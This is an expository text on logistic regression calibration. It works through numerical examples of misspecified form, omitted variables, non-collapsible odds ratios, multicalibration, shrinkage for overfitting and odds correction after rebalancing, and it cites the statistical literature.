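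This model predicts a risk of 0.367 for everyone. It is perfectly calibrated, because 36.7 percent of people have the event, but it underestimates the risk by 0.13 in the outer groups and overestimates it by 0.27 in the middle group. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 0.40, they will treat nobody, although two-thirds of the population have a true risk of 0.50.

Kubkowski and Mielniczuk show that, in general, all the slopes are zero with unlimited data exactly when the outcome has zero covariance with every predictor. Apart from degenerate cases, this cannot happen if the true risk rises steadily with some weighted sum of the predictors. The perfect calibration in this example also depends on the U being exactly symmetric. If the last group's risk is 0.60 instead of 0.50, the fitted values become 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45 for groups whose true risks are 0.50, 0.10 and 0.60.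 A calibration curve would show these errors clearly.

Calibration therefore does not establish that a model has the right form. *Predicting accurate probabilities with a ranking loss* (Menon, Jiang and colleagues, 2012) shows that if a calibrated model also ranks cases as well as any function of the predictors could, its predicted risks equal the true risks given those predictors. The three-group model is miscalibrated but has the best possible ranking, so replacing each predicted risk with the event frequency among people given that prediction would correct it. The same replacement cannot help in the U-shaped example, which is already calibrated but gives all three groups the same predicted risk and so does not rank them.

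A wrong link function can usually be repaired. If the true risk rises with a weighted sum of the predictors and the predictors are normally distributed, a theorem by Ruud, discussed by Kubkowski and Mielniczuk, implies that logistic regression still finds the right weights, up to a common factor. It therefore ranks people correctly even though the predicted risks are inaccurate. There is no such guarantee when the model is wrong about how the predictors combine, and the analyst has to find those errors by looking at the predictors themselves.

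*Benchmarking Goodness-of-Fit and Calibration Algorithms for Logistic Regression Classifiers* (Ebrahim and El-Kotory, 2026) gives a real example with 188 births, 58 of them of babies under 2,500 grams. The model uses the mother's age, weight, race and smoking, but omits two interactions that earlier analysts had found in these data, between age and weight and between smoking and weight. Nearly all the tests of fit fail to reject the model. The calibration slope is about 1 and the intercept about 0, as they must be in the fitting data. Two tests that group births with identical predictor values do reject the model (p = 0.027 and 0.013), although these p-values are approximate because few births share the same values. A smoothed calibration curve also suggests misfit, because it waves around the diagonal and dips below it at predicted risks of 0.4 to 0.5. Adding the interactions straightens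 the curve, which Ebrahim and El-Kotory take as confirmation that the wave was real. With only 58 events this is weak evidence, because extra terms tend to improve the curve in the fitting data whether or not they belong in the model.

### Checking the form while building the model

The cheapest check is a plot for each continuous predictor. The analyst divides the cases into five or ten groups by the value of the predictor, calculates the log-odds of the event rate in each group and plots them against the group's average value. The points should lie roughly on a straight line. In the three-group example they are −2.20, −2.20 and 0.85, and in the U-shaped example they are 0, −2.20 and 0, so the plot reveals both errors, including the one that calibration cannot detect. The points are noisy, with a standard error of about 1/√(np(1 − p)) for n cases with event rate p. For 100 people and a rate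 of 10 percent this is 0.33, so small bends mean little. (If a group has no events, adding 0.5 to the counts of events and non-events keeps the log-odds finite.)

When predictors are correlated, the plot for one of them also reflects the others, so the next step is to allow the predictor a nonlinear effect in the full model. Indicator terms do this crudely, by dividing the predictor into categories with a separate level for each. This assumes that risk is constant within a category and jumps at its edge.

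A restricted cubic spline is smoother. The analyst chooses a few values of the predictor, called knots. Between neighboring knots the log-odds follow a cubic polynomial, and the pieces join without any jump in height, slope or curvature. Beyond the outermost knots the curve is a straight line, because there are usually too few cases there to estimate a bend. With three knots a < b < c, the model needs just one term besides x:

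(x − a)₊³ − (x − b)₊³·(c − a)/(c − b) + (x − c)₊³·(b − a)/(c − b)

Here (u)₊ is u if u is positive and 0 otherwise. Above c, the cubic and quadratic parts cancel, which leaves a straight line. Each further knot adds a term. If the true log-odds are linear in the predictor, the coefficients of the nonlinear terms are all zero, so a likelihood ratio test of those terms tests linearity. Ebrahim and colleagues use a spline in this way in a study of 8,873 seriously ill hospital patients. A model of death in hospital that was linear in ten predictors fitted poorly, and they measured its misfit against a model with a spline in mean blood pressure.

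To test an interaction, the analyst adds the product of two predictors to the model. Ten predictors have 45 pairs, and testing each at the 5 percent level would make about two look significant by chance. Listing a few plausible pairs in advance and testing them together is better.

Link tests add variables that depend only on the model's own fitted values. Stukel's test adds two. One is η²/2 for cases with a fitted value above 0.5 and zero for the rest, and the other is −η²/2 for cases below 0.5 and zero for the rest. Their coefficients bend the upper and lower halves of the curve separately. Pregibon's test also uses two variables, which *Asymptotic consistency and order specification for logistic classifier chains in multi-label learning* (2016) gives as

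w₁ = ½(log²p − log²(1 − p))

w₂ = −½(log²p + log²(1 − p))

Adding w₁ changes both tails of the curve in the same way, and adding w₂ makes the curve asymmetric. In both tests the added coefficients are zero if the logit link is right. If either test rejects the logit link, the analyst can refit the model with another link, such as the complementary log-log.

A link test can be significant even when the link is correct. In simulations by Ebrahim and colleagues with 1,000 cases, a variant of Stukel's test rejected the logistic model in 73 percent of datasets when the true link was complementary log-log, in only 8 percent when it was probit, and in 98 percent when the model omitted the square of a predictor. Recording errors can also produce significant results. When one record in 1,000 had its predictor multiplied by −4, Stukel's original test rejected a correct model 37 percent of the time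 instead of 5 percent. In the U-shaped example, a link test is useless because η is the same for everyone, which is a good reason to plot the predictors before testing the link.

These checks may leave several candidate models, which should then be compared by their log loss on cases not used in fitting. Log loss on the fitting data can't be used to choose between them, because adding terms never increases it. In cross-validation, the analyst splits the data into, say, ten parts, fits each candidate on nine, scores it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been used once for testing. This comparison can detect both kinds of wrong shape. With plenty of data, switching to a model of the right form lowers the log loss from 0.449 to 0.420 in the three-group example and from 0.657 to 0.570 in the U-shaped one.

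### When to keep the simple form

In large samples, the random error in estimating each extra coefficient adds about 1/(2n) to the expected log loss on new data, where n is the number of cases in the fit. Suppose that four spline terms would lower the log loss by 0.001 if their coefficients were known exactly. Estimating them adds about 4/(2n), so they improve predictions only with more than 2,000 cases. Changing the link adds no coefficients, so it avoids this increase. For the flour beetles, Ebrahim and colleagues report an AIC (a measure of fit that penalizes extra coefficients) of 368.7 with the complementary log-log link and 376.5 with the logit. The complementary log-log link therefore improves the log loss by about 0.008 per beetle.

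With little data, a simple but wrong shape can easily be the better choice. In the three-group example, a model with indicator terms predicts each group's observed event rate. With only ten people per group, that rate has a standard error of 0.095 in the middle group, nearly as large as the straight-line model's error of 0.117 with unlimited data. There is also a 35 percent chance that none of the ten people in the middle group has the event. The indicator model would then predict zero risk for that group, and its log loss would be infinite if a new member had the event. With 1,000 people per group, the standard error is below 0.01, and there is no reason to keep the straight line.

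The simulations by Wichmann and Hill show the same trade-off for the ceiling. With 480 trials or more, estimating the ceiling removed the bias in the slope. With 120 trials, the estimated slopes were somewhat too high, and fixing the ceiling at 1 did no worse if the observer rarely lapsed. According to the website of the Palamedes Toolbox, software for fitting such curves, the ceiling is difficult to estimate because changes in it can offset changes in the curve's slope and position, so many different curves fit the same data about equally well. Wichmann and Hill therefore recommend estimating the ceiling only within a narrow range, such as 0.94 to 1. An analyst with a small dataset can likewise limit splines and interactions to the one or two predictors where subject knowledge suggests a bend, and keep straight lines for the rest.

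## What omitted variables do to the meaning of a predicted probability

Even a model with the correct functional form for its predictors usually leaves out other causes of the outcome. Each fitted value is then an average over people who have the same predictor values but different risks. These averages can match event frequencies perfectly, but they depend on how common the omitted causes are, and someone who knows more about a person may have good reason to use a different probability.

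### A calibrated model that leaves out a cause

Suppose that two independent binary variables, X and Z, affect the risk of a disease, and that each equals 1 for half of the population.

| | Risk if Z = 0 | Risk if Z = 1 | Average over Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X = 0 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| X = 1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |

The four log-odds are −2.20, 0, 0 and 2.20, so a logistic regression on X and Z reproduces the risks exactly. In that model, X multiplies the odds by 9 at either value of Z, from 1/9 to 1 when Z is 0 and from 1 to 9 when Z is 1.

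Now suppose nobody has recorded Z. A logistic regression on X alone has two coefficients for two groups, so it is saturated, and with unlimited data its fitted values are the event rates, 0.30 and 0.70. Since X is the model's only predictor, these predictions satisfy even strong calibration. But given both X and Z, nobody's risk is 0.30 or 0.70. Half of the people with a predicted risk of 0.70 have a risk of 0.50, and the other half have a risk of 0.90. No calibration check that uses only X and the outcomes can reveal this.

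The model loses information by omitting Z. Adding Z would raise the c statistic from 0.70 to 0.80 and lower the expected Brier score from 0.21 to 0.17. If treatment is worthwhile only above a risk of 0.60, following the model without Z means treating everyone with X = 1, although half of them have a risk of 0.50.

Omitting Z also means the model can become miscalibrated in a new population. Suppose Z equals 1 for 80 percent of people there, still independently of X. The risk given X = 0 is now 0.2 × 0.10 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.42, and the risk given X = 1 is 0.2 × 0.50 + 0.8 × 0.90 = 0.82. The unchanged model still predicts 0.30 and 0.70, so it is too low by 0.12 for everyone. A model that included Z would still be exactly right, because the risks given both variables have not changed. If only the prevalence of X had changed, the smaller model would also have stayed calibrated, as long as X and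 Z remained independent. Because X and the predicted risks have the same distribution as before, the user needs outcomes from the new population to notice the error and recalibrate.

### Why the coefficient shrinks without confounding

Without Z, the odds ratio for X is (0.70/0.30)/(0.30/0.70), or 5.4, and the coefficient falls from 2.20 to 1.69. Z is equally common at both values of X, so the fall cannot be due to confounding, which arises when an omitted cause is more common at one value of a predictor than at another.

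This happens because odds ratios are non-collapsible. Without confounding, a collapsible measure of association has a value in the whole population that is a weighted average of its values within the groups. The risk difference is collapsible, and here it is 0.40 at each value of Z and 0.40 overall. The risk ratio is also collapsible, and it is 5 and 1.8 in the two groups and 2.3 overall. The odds ratio is 9 in both groups but 5.4 overall, whereas any weighted average of the group values would be 9. Gail, Wieand and Piantadosi analyzed the problem in 1984 for randomized experiments, where random assignment rules out systematic confounding. Pearce (2026), in *Collapsibility in case-control studies*, treats it as well established that the odds ratio is non-collapsible.

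Daniel, Zhang and Farewell (2020), in *Making apples from oranges*, explain where the shrinkage comes from. If X multiplies the odds by 9, it changes a risk of r to

g(r) = 9r/(1 + 8r)

Multiplying the odds by 9 changes a risk of 0.10 to 0.50 and a risk of 0.50 to 0.90, and the average of the two results is 0.70. The same function changes the average risk of 0.30 to 0.79. The function is concave, so by Jensen's inequality the average of its values is lower than its value at the average. A model that omits Z therefore has to fit a change from 0.30 to 0.70, which corresponds to an odds ratio of 5.4 rather than 9.

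The shrinkage can be severe. In an example by Daniel and colleagues, a randomized treatment multiplies everyone's odds by 10, and an omitted variable shifts the log-odds by an amount uniformly distributed between −10 and 10. Most people are then almost certain to have the event, or almost certain not to, with or without treatment. Overall, treatment raises the event rate from 50 to about 62 percent, an odds ratio of about 1.6.

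Confounding can change the odds ratio in the opposite direction from averaging over an omitted variable. Karlson, Popham and Holm (2021), in *Marginal and Conditional Confounding Using Logits*, construct data on 1,000 people in which the odds ratio for X is 2.67 at both values of Z, and people with X = 1 are more likely to have Z = 1. If Z were equally common at both values of X, averaging over Z would lower the odds ratio to 1.76. Confounding raises it, so a model without Z gives 2.30.

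The fitted values in that model are 0.48 and 0.68, which match the event frequencies exactly, but they describe people who happen to have X = 0 or X = 1. If Z had its overall frequency in both groups, the risks would be about 0.52 and 0.65. So if Z is the only confounder, changing X from 0 to 1 would raise the average risk by 0.14, not 0.20. This is why we can't infer the effect of an intervention from the fact that a model's predictions are calibrated.

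### A normally distributed omitted variable

Omitted causes are usually numerous, and their combined contribution to the log-odds is often closer to a bell curve than to a coin flip. Suppose that this contribution, u, is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance σ², and independent of the predictors in the model. For a single omitted variable, σ² is the variable's variance times its squared coefficient. Leaving u out then divides the other coefficients by approximately

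√(1 + 0.346σ²)

Pavlou, Ambler and colleagues (2015), in *A note on obtaining correct marginal predictions from a random intercepts model*, credit this approximation to Zeger and colleagues. It replaces the logistic curve with the cumulative normal distribution Φ, which is very similar after rescaling:

1/(1 + e^(−η)) ≈ Φ(0.588η)

The constant 0.588 is 16√3/(15π), and its square is 0.346. Φ(0.588η) is the probability that a standard normal error is below 0.588η. Adding u to η has the same effect as increasing the variance of that error from 1 to 1 + 0.346σ², so the average over u is exactly Φ(0.588η/√(1 + 0.346σ²)). Converting this back to a logistic curve leaves η divided by √(1 + 0.346σ²).

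A simulation in the sociologist Carina Mood's 2010 article *Logistic Regression* can be used to test the approximation. Two independent predictors have standard normal distributions, the first has a true coefficient of 1, and the model omits the second. When the second has a coefficient of 0.5, 1 or 2, the estimated coefficient of the first averages 0.95, 0.84 or 0.61. The approximation gives 0.96, 0.86 and 0.65. Mood's formula, which uses 0.304 in place of 0.346, is slightly less accurate here and gives 0.97, 0.88 and 0.67.

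The approximation is not exact, because the averaged curve is not exactly logistic. The log-odds of a logistic curve have the same slope everywhere, but averaging over u flattens the slope in the middle more than at the ends. Far down the left side of a logistic curve, the risk is close to e^η, and averaging multiplies it by a constant, e^(σ²/2), which raises the log-odds without changing their slope. With σ² = 4, the slope of the averaged log-odds is about 0.61 at the center and approaches 1 at both ends.

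| Log-odds at the mean of u | Risk at the mean of u | Risk averaged over u | Approximate average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| −2 | 0.12 | 0.225 | 0.215 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 0.068 | 0.070 |
| −8 | 0.0003 | 0.0023 | 0.0056 |

When a predictor is continuous, omitting another variable usually makes the model slightly misspecified, even if the complete model is exactly logistic. The resulting errors are largest relative to the risk when the risk is very low.

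There are exceptions. Gory, Craigmile and MacEachern (2016), in *Marginally Interpretable Generalized Linear Mixed Models*, list combinations of link function and distribution for which averaging preserves the curve. A probit curve averaged over a normal variable is again a probit curve. For the logistic curve, the omitted contribution must follow a special "bridge" distribution, which Wang and Louis derived in 2003. *Marginally interpretable spatial logistic regression with bridge processes* (2024) gives its density as

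sin(φπ)/(2π(cosh(φu) + cos(φπ)))

Here φ is between 0 and 1, and averaging multiplies every coefficient by exactly φ. We have no particular reason to expect real omitted variables to follow this distribution.

When the omitted variables cause only moderate variation in the log-odds, the change of shape has little effect on calibration. Pavlou and colleagues simulated patients in 100 medical centers, where each center shifts its patients' log-odds by a normally distributed amount. They fitted models to 1,000 patients from 20 centers and tested them on patients from the remaining centers. In their most extreme setting, the variance of the shifts, σ², was about 1.4. Ordinary logistic regression, which ignores the centers, had a median calibration slope of 0.96 and an intercept of 0.004 on the new patients.

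A model that included the centers gave much worse predictions in the simulation when the center effect was set to zero, its average, as some users do for a patient from an unknown center. This gives the risk in an average center, which is more extreme than the average risk across centers, and the calibration slope fell to 0.79. Averaging the predicted risks over the distribution of center effects brought the slope back to 0.98. The same mistake is possible in the coin-flip example. If a user has the full model but does not know a person's Z, entering its average of 0.5 gives predictions of 0.25 and 0.75, while averaging the risks over Z gives the correct 0.30 and 0.70. When a predictor is missing, users should therefore average the risks over its distribution.

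### The dispute over comparing coefficients

Mood's 2010 article, which had more than 1,000 citations by early 2017, convinced many sociologists that omitted variables make logistic regression hard to interpret. Mood argues that a coefficient reflects both the size of an effect and how much variation the model leaves unexplained. Mood therefore warns against comparing coefficients between models with different predictors, and even between groups, samples or periods when the predictors are the same.

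In the coin-flip example, the odds ratio for X among people with the same Z is 9 in both the original population and the one where Z is common. A model without Z gives X an odds ratio of 5.4 in the original population and 6.3 in the other, so an analyst might wrongly conclude that X has a stronger effect where Z is common.

Critics of Mood accept the mathematics but dispute what follows from it. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, point out that the term "unobserved heterogeneity" covers two separate arguments, one of which treats the yes-or-no outcome as a sign that a hidden continuous quantity, such as a propensity to vote, has crossed a threshold. Jake Westfall's blog post *Logistic regression is not fucked* (2018) describes a campaign that raises turnout from 10 to 25 percent. The campaign may have raised everyone's propensity, or only spread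 the propensities out so that more people crossed the threshold, and turnout data cannot distinguish the two. Westfall replies that this rarely matters, since the purpose was to get people to vote. Kuha and Mills support this with a sample of 84 articles that cite Mood and analyze a yes-or-no outcome. None explicitly distinguished the observed outcome from a hidden one, and a hidden quantity was even arguably of interest in only 17 percent.

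The other argument concerns non-collapsibility and does not assume a hidden quantity. If the odds ratio for X is 9 at both values of Z but 5.4 when Z is omitted, it is unclear to whom 5.4 applies, since everyone has one value of Z or the other. Westfall answers that it applies to a population in which X is known and Z is not. Maarten Buis takes the same view in the slides *Logistic regression: Why we often can do what we think we can do* (2015). A probability expresses how likely an event is given some information, so "probabilities only exist within the context of a specific model". On this view, adding Z produces an estimate of a different probability, rather than a better estimate of the same one. The coefficient of X should change too, because better-informed predictions can lie closer to 0 and 1, which leaves more room for X to have an effect.

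Researchers disagree less about the predicted probabilities. Mood simulated students whose chance of entering university depends on IQ and sex, which are uncorrelated. Adding sex to the model raised the coefficient of IQ from 0.80 to 0.99. But at each level of IQ, the average of the larger model's predictions for boys and girls was almost identical to the prediction from the model without sex. Mood stresses this in a later paper, *Logistic regression: Uncovering unobserved heterogeneity* (2017), and says the problem lies entirely in how people interpret the coefficients.

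Mood still prefers to report effects as differences in probability, which barely change when an uncorrelated variable enters the model. Buis considers this stability a defect, since new information ought to change a measure of effect. The better measure depends on the purpose. A health service that wants to know how many cases X causes needs the difference of 0.40, which is the same with or without Z. But Mood's practical warning holds under any philosophy of probability, because a change in the coefficient of X may only reflect a change in Z.

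Buis's defense of reading fitted values as probabilities applies when the model omits variables, but not when it assumes the wrong shape for the relationship between the predictor and the event. In the three-group example, the fitted value of 0.217 is not the probability of the event given the predictor, because the event rate at that value of the predictor is 0.10.

### Reference classes and individual risk

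Two doctors use perfectly calibrated models to predict an outcome for the same person, who has X = 1 and Z = 0. The doctor who has recorded only X predicts a probability of 0.70, and the doctor who has recorded only Z predicts 0.30. Both predictions are correct frequencies, the first among people with X = 1 and the second among people with Z = 0. Among people with both X = 1 and Z = 0, the frequency is 0.50.

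Philosophers call this the reference-class problem. Everyone belongs to countless groups with different event frequencies, and the frequencies alone do not settle which group to use. John Venn described the problem in the nineteenth century, and Hans Reichenbach later proposed using the narrowest group for which reliable statistics exist. His rule favors 0.50 in the example, but it does not remove the problem. A statistician can always define a narrower group, and eventually it has too few people for a reliable frequency. Several equally narrow groups may also give different answers, as happens with the two doctors if nobody has data on X and Z together.

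As we narrow the group using more facts about a person, the group's risk eventually reaches 0 or 1 if such facts fully determine the outcome. If some chance is irreducible, the risk may end at a number in between. We cannot tell these possibilities apart from data with one outcome per person. For example, if 70 percent of people with X = 1 have the event, everyone may have a risk of 0.70, half may have 0.50 and half 0.90, or 70 percent may be certain to have it and the rest immune. Gory and colleagues make the general point that when each individual risk produces only one yes-or-no outcome, the outcomes depend on the average risk and carry no information about how much the risks vary.

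Repeated outcomes would help distinguish the three cases. If we could observe each person twice, with independent outcomes and unchanged risk, the event would occur both times for 49 percent of people in the first case, 53 percent in the second and 70 percent in the third. This may be possible for migraines or machine faults, but not for death or a first heart attack.

Software can nevertheless report an estimate of the hidden variation from only one outcome per individual. Gory and colleagues discuss a result by Kim and Kim, who showed that in a standard model with a logistic curve for each individual, the estimated variance converges to the true one even with such data. This works because hidden variation changes the shape of the averaged curve, so the estimate depends on the assumption that the individual curves are exactly logistic. When Gory and colleagues rewrote the model so that the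 averaged curve stays the same whatever the variance, the data no longer contained any information about the variance.

Calibration does not require knowing any individual's own risk. *Criteria for evaluating risk prediction of multiple outcomes* assigns each individual a probability of their own, but even strong calibration concerns only the average of these probabilities among people with the same predictors. A doctor can thus say "of 100 people with these recorded characteristics, about 70 have the disease" without claiming that the patient's own risk is 0.70, a claim that outcome data of this kind cannot support.

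### Calibration in many groups at once

A model's developer can require the predictions to be calibrated in many reference classes at once, instead of choosing one. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson et al., 2017) calls this multicalibration and proposes it as a protection against discrimination. The developer first specifies a collection of groups, which may overlap, such as women, people over 60 and smokers. In each group, and for every predicted risk r, the share of members with that prediction who have the event must be within a tolerance α of r. The definition exempts a small part of each group.

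The predictions 0.30 and 0.70 from the model without Z fail this test if the collection includes the two groups defined by Z. Among people with a predicted risk of 0.70, 90 percent have the event if Z is 1 and 50 percent if Z is 0. The balance property does not ensure that a model passes the test, because it can guarantee only that a group's predicted and observed totals match, not that they match at each predicted risk within the group.

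Multicalibration can be a very strict requirement when groups overlap. In the coin-flip example, if the collection contains the four groups X = 0, X = 1, Z = 0 and Z = 1, the only exactly multicalibrated predictions are the true risks of 0.10, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.90, even if no group is defined by a combination of X and Z. With only the two Z groups, predicting 0.30 when Z = 0 and 0.70 when Z = 1 would be enough. The strength of multicalibration therefore depends on the collection of groups, and multicalibration does not guarantee strong calibration.

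A developer can achieve multicalibration by repeated correction. The developer looks for a group and a predicted risk where the event frequency is off by more than α, changes the prediction for those people to their event frequency, and searches again. Each correction lowers the expected Brier score by the share of the population it affects times the square of the change. Starting from predictions of 0.30 and 0.70, four corrections of 0.20, each for a quarter of the population, lower the score from 0.21 to 0.17 and produce the true risks. Because the score cannot fall below zero, the process must end if every correction affects some minimum share of people. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that for any collection of large groups there is a multicalibrated predictor only slightly more complex than a description of the groups. The groups must be large because the developer estimates their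 event frequencies from data.

A model that is calibrated at each value of Z also stays calibrated when the share of people with Z = 1 changes, for example from 50 to 80 percent, provided that nothing changes within the groups. If a share r of the people with predicted risk r have the event in both Z groups, the same share have it in any mixture of the two. But the developer must have recorded Z to get this protection. A model that uses only X cannot be calibrated in both groups, and without data on Z, nobody can test its calibration in each group.

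## Small samples, rebalanced data and new populations

A logistic regression with the right form can still give inaccurate predicted risks if it was fitted to too few cases or if the analyst changed the event rate before fitting. If the form is wrong, applying the model to a population with a different mix of people can by itself make the predictions worse.

### Why small samples make predictions too extreme

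Maximum likelihood fits the random variation in a sample along with its real patterns. The linear predictor of a new case is therefore the true log-odds plus an error from the estimated coefficients. These errors make the linear predictors more spread out than the true log-odds. A very high linear predictor probably includes a positive error, and a very low one a negative error. So the event is less common than predicted among new cases with a high predicted risk, and more common than predicted among those with a low predicted risk. Because of this overfitting, the calibration slope, which is exactly 1 in the fitting data, is on average below 1 in new data.

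Van Houwelingen and Le Cessie proposed a formula in 1990 that estimates the slope in new data from the fit itself. Pate, Martin and Riley (2026), in *Agreement between heuristic shrinkage factor and optimal shrinkage factors in logistic regression*, write it as

S = 1 − Q/LR

Here Q is the number of coefficients apart from the intercept, and LR is twice the gain in log-likelihood over a model with only an intercept. A predictor with no effect adds about 1 to LR by chance, so Q/LR is roughly the share of the gain due to chance. With 10 predictors and an LR of 40, the expected slope is 0.75. If the average risk is about one half, a predicted risk of 0.90 corresponds to an event frequency of about 0.84.

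The problem persists in large datasets that also have many predictors. Sur and Candès (2018), in *A Modern Maximum-Likelihood Theory for High-dimensional Logistic Regression*, simulated 4,000 cases with 800 independent predictors and fitted a correctly specified model. The true log-odds had a variance of 5, so about 95 percent of the true risks lay between 0.011 and 0.989. With these five cases per predictor, the estimated coefficients scattered around 1.5 times their true values, although analysts often consider five or ten enough for nearly unbiased estimates. The estimates for predictors with no effect had a standard deviation of 4.75, whereas the textbook formula gives 2.66. With ten cases per predictor, the coefficients were still too large by a factor of 1.17.

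These figures determine the calibration. With 800 predictors, new cases with a predicted risk of 0.90 (a linear predictor of 2.20) have true log-odds that average only about 1.05, with a standard deviation of 1.2, so about 69 percent have the event. With 400 predictors, about 81 percent do. Sur and Candès found the same inflation of the coefficients when the predictors were simulated genotypes coded 0, 1 or 2 instead of normally distributed variables. *The Asymptotic Distribution of the MLE in High-dimensional Logistic Models* (2020) extends the theory to correlated predictors.

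In *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence*, Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021) prove that predicted risks are too extreme when the ratio of predictors to cases, d/n, is small enough. The event frequency is below every predicted risk above 0.5 and above every predicted risk below 0.5, by an amount roughly proportional to d/n. The proof assumes that the logistic model is correct and fitted without a penalty, that the predictors are normally distributed, and that d grows in proportion to n. In simulations with 100 predictors, the gap appeared at every sample size they tried, from 400 to 10,000 cases.

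In classical theory, by contrast, the number of predictors stays fixed as n grows. The calibration error at any given predicted risk is then about equally likely to be positive or negative, and it shrinks like 1/√n. The two results are compatible because a fitted model has both random and systematic error, and the systematic error matters most when there are many predictors. A model with only a few predictors can easily turn out underconfident by chance.

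Real data rarely follow a logistic model exactly, so a real model's overconfidence might come from misspecification instead. *Don't Just Blame Over-parametrization for Over-confidence* tests this on 25,000 photographs, each with 3,072 features. A logistic regression that sorted the photographs into five categories was overconfident on new photographs. Bai and colleagues then replaced the true categories with random ones drawn from the fitted model's probabilities, which made the logistic form exactly right, and refitted the model. The overconfidence increased, so misspecification was not needed to produce it.

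### What shrinkage can and cannot do

Shrinkage pulls predicted risks towards the average. The simplest version multiplies every coefficient except the intercept by the same factor S, then adjusts the intercept so that the predicted number of events equals the observed number. The formula above gives one estimate of S, and the bootstrap gives another. For the bootstrap estimate, the analyst draws at least 200 samples with replacement from the data, fits the model to each, calculates each fit's calibration slope on the original data, and uses the average slope as S. Ridge and lasso regression instead build a penalty into the fit, and the analyst usually chooses its strength by cross-validation. All these methods aim to bring the calibration slope in new data close to 1.

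Penalization and shrinkage correct overfitting on average, but an analyst has only one dataset. In *Penalization and shrinkage methods produced unreliable clinical prediction models*, Riley, Snell and colleagues (2021) simulated datasets of 100 to 1,000 cases with 20 predictors, 15 of them noise. At the smallest sample sizes, some methods produced models whose calibration slopes in new data ranged from about 0 to 5. In large samples the slopes were much more consistent, for example between 0.8 and 1.2, but there was little overfitting to correct.

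The amount of shrinkage has to be estimated from the same small sample as the coefficients, so it is uncertain too. Riley and colleagues give the example of a linear regression for blood pressure with seven predictors. With 262 patients, the bootstrap estimate of S was 0.94, with a 95 percent interval from 0.77 to 1.18. With a random 50 of these patients, it was 0.78, with an interval from 0.43 to 1.21, so it was unclear whether the coefficients should shrink at all. Pate and colleagues cite earlier work in which the estimated and ideal amounts of shrinkage were negatively correlated. This makes sense for the formula, because when chance makes the predictors look stronger than they are, LR is large and S is close to 1, even though the exaggerated coefficients need more shrinkage than usual.

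Pate and colleagues compared the formula and bootstrap estimates of S in more than 14,000 simulated settings. The formula tended to overestimate S, and so shrink too little, when the c statistic was above 0.8, and to underestimate S when the c statistic was near 0.6. Its average bias was 0.077 in absolute value, compared with 0.024 for the bootstrap. They recommend the bootstrap but warn that it offers no guarantee in a single small dataset.

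Researchers often choose a sample size that should give an average calibration slope of 0.9. According to Pavlou, Omar and Ambler (2025), in *Formalising Sample Size Calculations for the Development of Risk Prediction Models*, the slope then varies too much from sample to sample when the model has few predictors. For an event rate of 10 percent and a c statistic of 0.7, a model with 12 predictors had a 73 percent chance of a slope between 0.85 and 1.15 at the recommended sample size. A model with 4 predictors had only a 54 percent chance, because the recommended sample is much smaller. Raising that chance to 80 percent required 2.7 times as many cases.

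A single penalty also shrinks strong, well-estimated effects along with the noise. In *Alternatives to default shrinkage methods can improve prediction accuracy, calibration, and coverage*, van de Wiel, Leday and colleagues (2025) show in a simulation that giving each coefficient its own penalty can improve the calibration of logistic regression. But no amount of shrinkage corrects a wrong functional form. In the three-group example with 3,000 people, LR is about 970 and there is only one predictor, so S is 0.999 and shrinkage hardly changes the fitted values.

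### Correcting for an altered event rate

When events are rare, analysts often fit the model to data in which events are more common. In a case-control study, researchers sample people with a disease and, separately, people without it. Undersampling discards some of the observations without the event, and oversampling duplicates observations with it. Class weights have the same effect because they count each event several times in the likelihood.

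Suppose the analyst keeps a share s₁ of the cases with the event and a share s₀ of the others, regardless of their predictors. Among cases with a true risk of p, the ratio of events to non-events in the training data is s₁p to s₀(1 − p), so the odds are

p/(1 − p) × s₁/s₀

The log-odds therefore shift by log(s₁/s₀) for everyone. If the model is correct, the intercept absorbs this shift and the other coefficients do not change. Dividing the fitted odds by s₁/s₀ recovers the true odds. If the true event rate is π and the rate in the training data is τ, this becomes

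true odds = fitted odds × [π/(1 − π)] ÷ [τ/(1 − τ)]

For example, suppose the true event rate is 2 percent but half the training data are events. The true odds are 0.02/0.98, or 1/49, and the training odds are 1. A fitted value of 0.80 means odds of 4, which the correction reduces to 4/49. The corrected risk is therefore 4/53, or about 7.5 percent. A fitted value of 0.50 becomes exactly 2 percent. The same correction applies if the analyst kept all the data but gave each event a weight of 49. The correction requires the true event rate, which a case-control study can't supply because the researchers chose the proportion of events.

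The correction is exact only if the model has the right form. Suppose the three groups from the earlier example have true risks of 0.5, 0.5 and 5 percent, for an overall rate of 2 percent.

| Risk factors | True risk | Fitted to the original data | Fitted to balanced data, then corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50% | 0.23% | 0.27% |
| 1 | 0.50% | 1.05% | 1.11% |
| 2 | 5.00% | 4.73% | 4.38% |
| Average | 2.00% | 2.00% | 1.92% |

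Balancing the data changes the slope from 1.54 to 1.41, and adjusting the intercept cannot undo that. The fit of a misspecified model depends on the sizes of the groups, and balancing raises the share of the group with two risk factors from 33 to 58 percent of the data because that group has most of the events. The corrected risks also lose the balance property, since they average 1.92 percent instead of 2. The errors are small here, but an analyst cannot know their size without comparing predictions with outcomes at the original event rate. A saturated model would give the true risks whether it was fitted to the original data or to the balanced data with the intercept corrected.

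Some analysts use Platt scaling instead of the formula, fitting a second logistic regression that predicts the outcome from the model's predictions. Phelps (2024), in *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling*, warns against doing this automatically. Platt scaling may be appropriate if it would also have calibrated the same model fitted to all the data.

### Does rebalancing help?

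The usual argument for rebalancing is that a model fitted to rare events "never predicts the event", which assumes that a positive prediction means a predicted risk above 0.5. *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues, 2022) tested rebalancing with logistic regressions for ovarian cancer in women with a tumor, about 20 percent of whom had cancer. With a threshold of 0.5, the ordinary model identified 31 percent of the cancers. Rebalancing raised this to around 70 percent, but so did lowering the ordinary model's threshold to the event rate. This follows from the odds correction, because a fitted value of 0.5 after balancing corresponds to a true risk equal to the event rate.

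Rebalancing caused the predicted probabilities to be severely overestimated. The calibration intercept was 0.06 without rebalancing and between −1.32 and −1.50 with it, while the c statistic hardly changed. At treatment thresholds of 0.3 or more, using the uncorrected predictions from the rebalanced models was worse than treating nobody.

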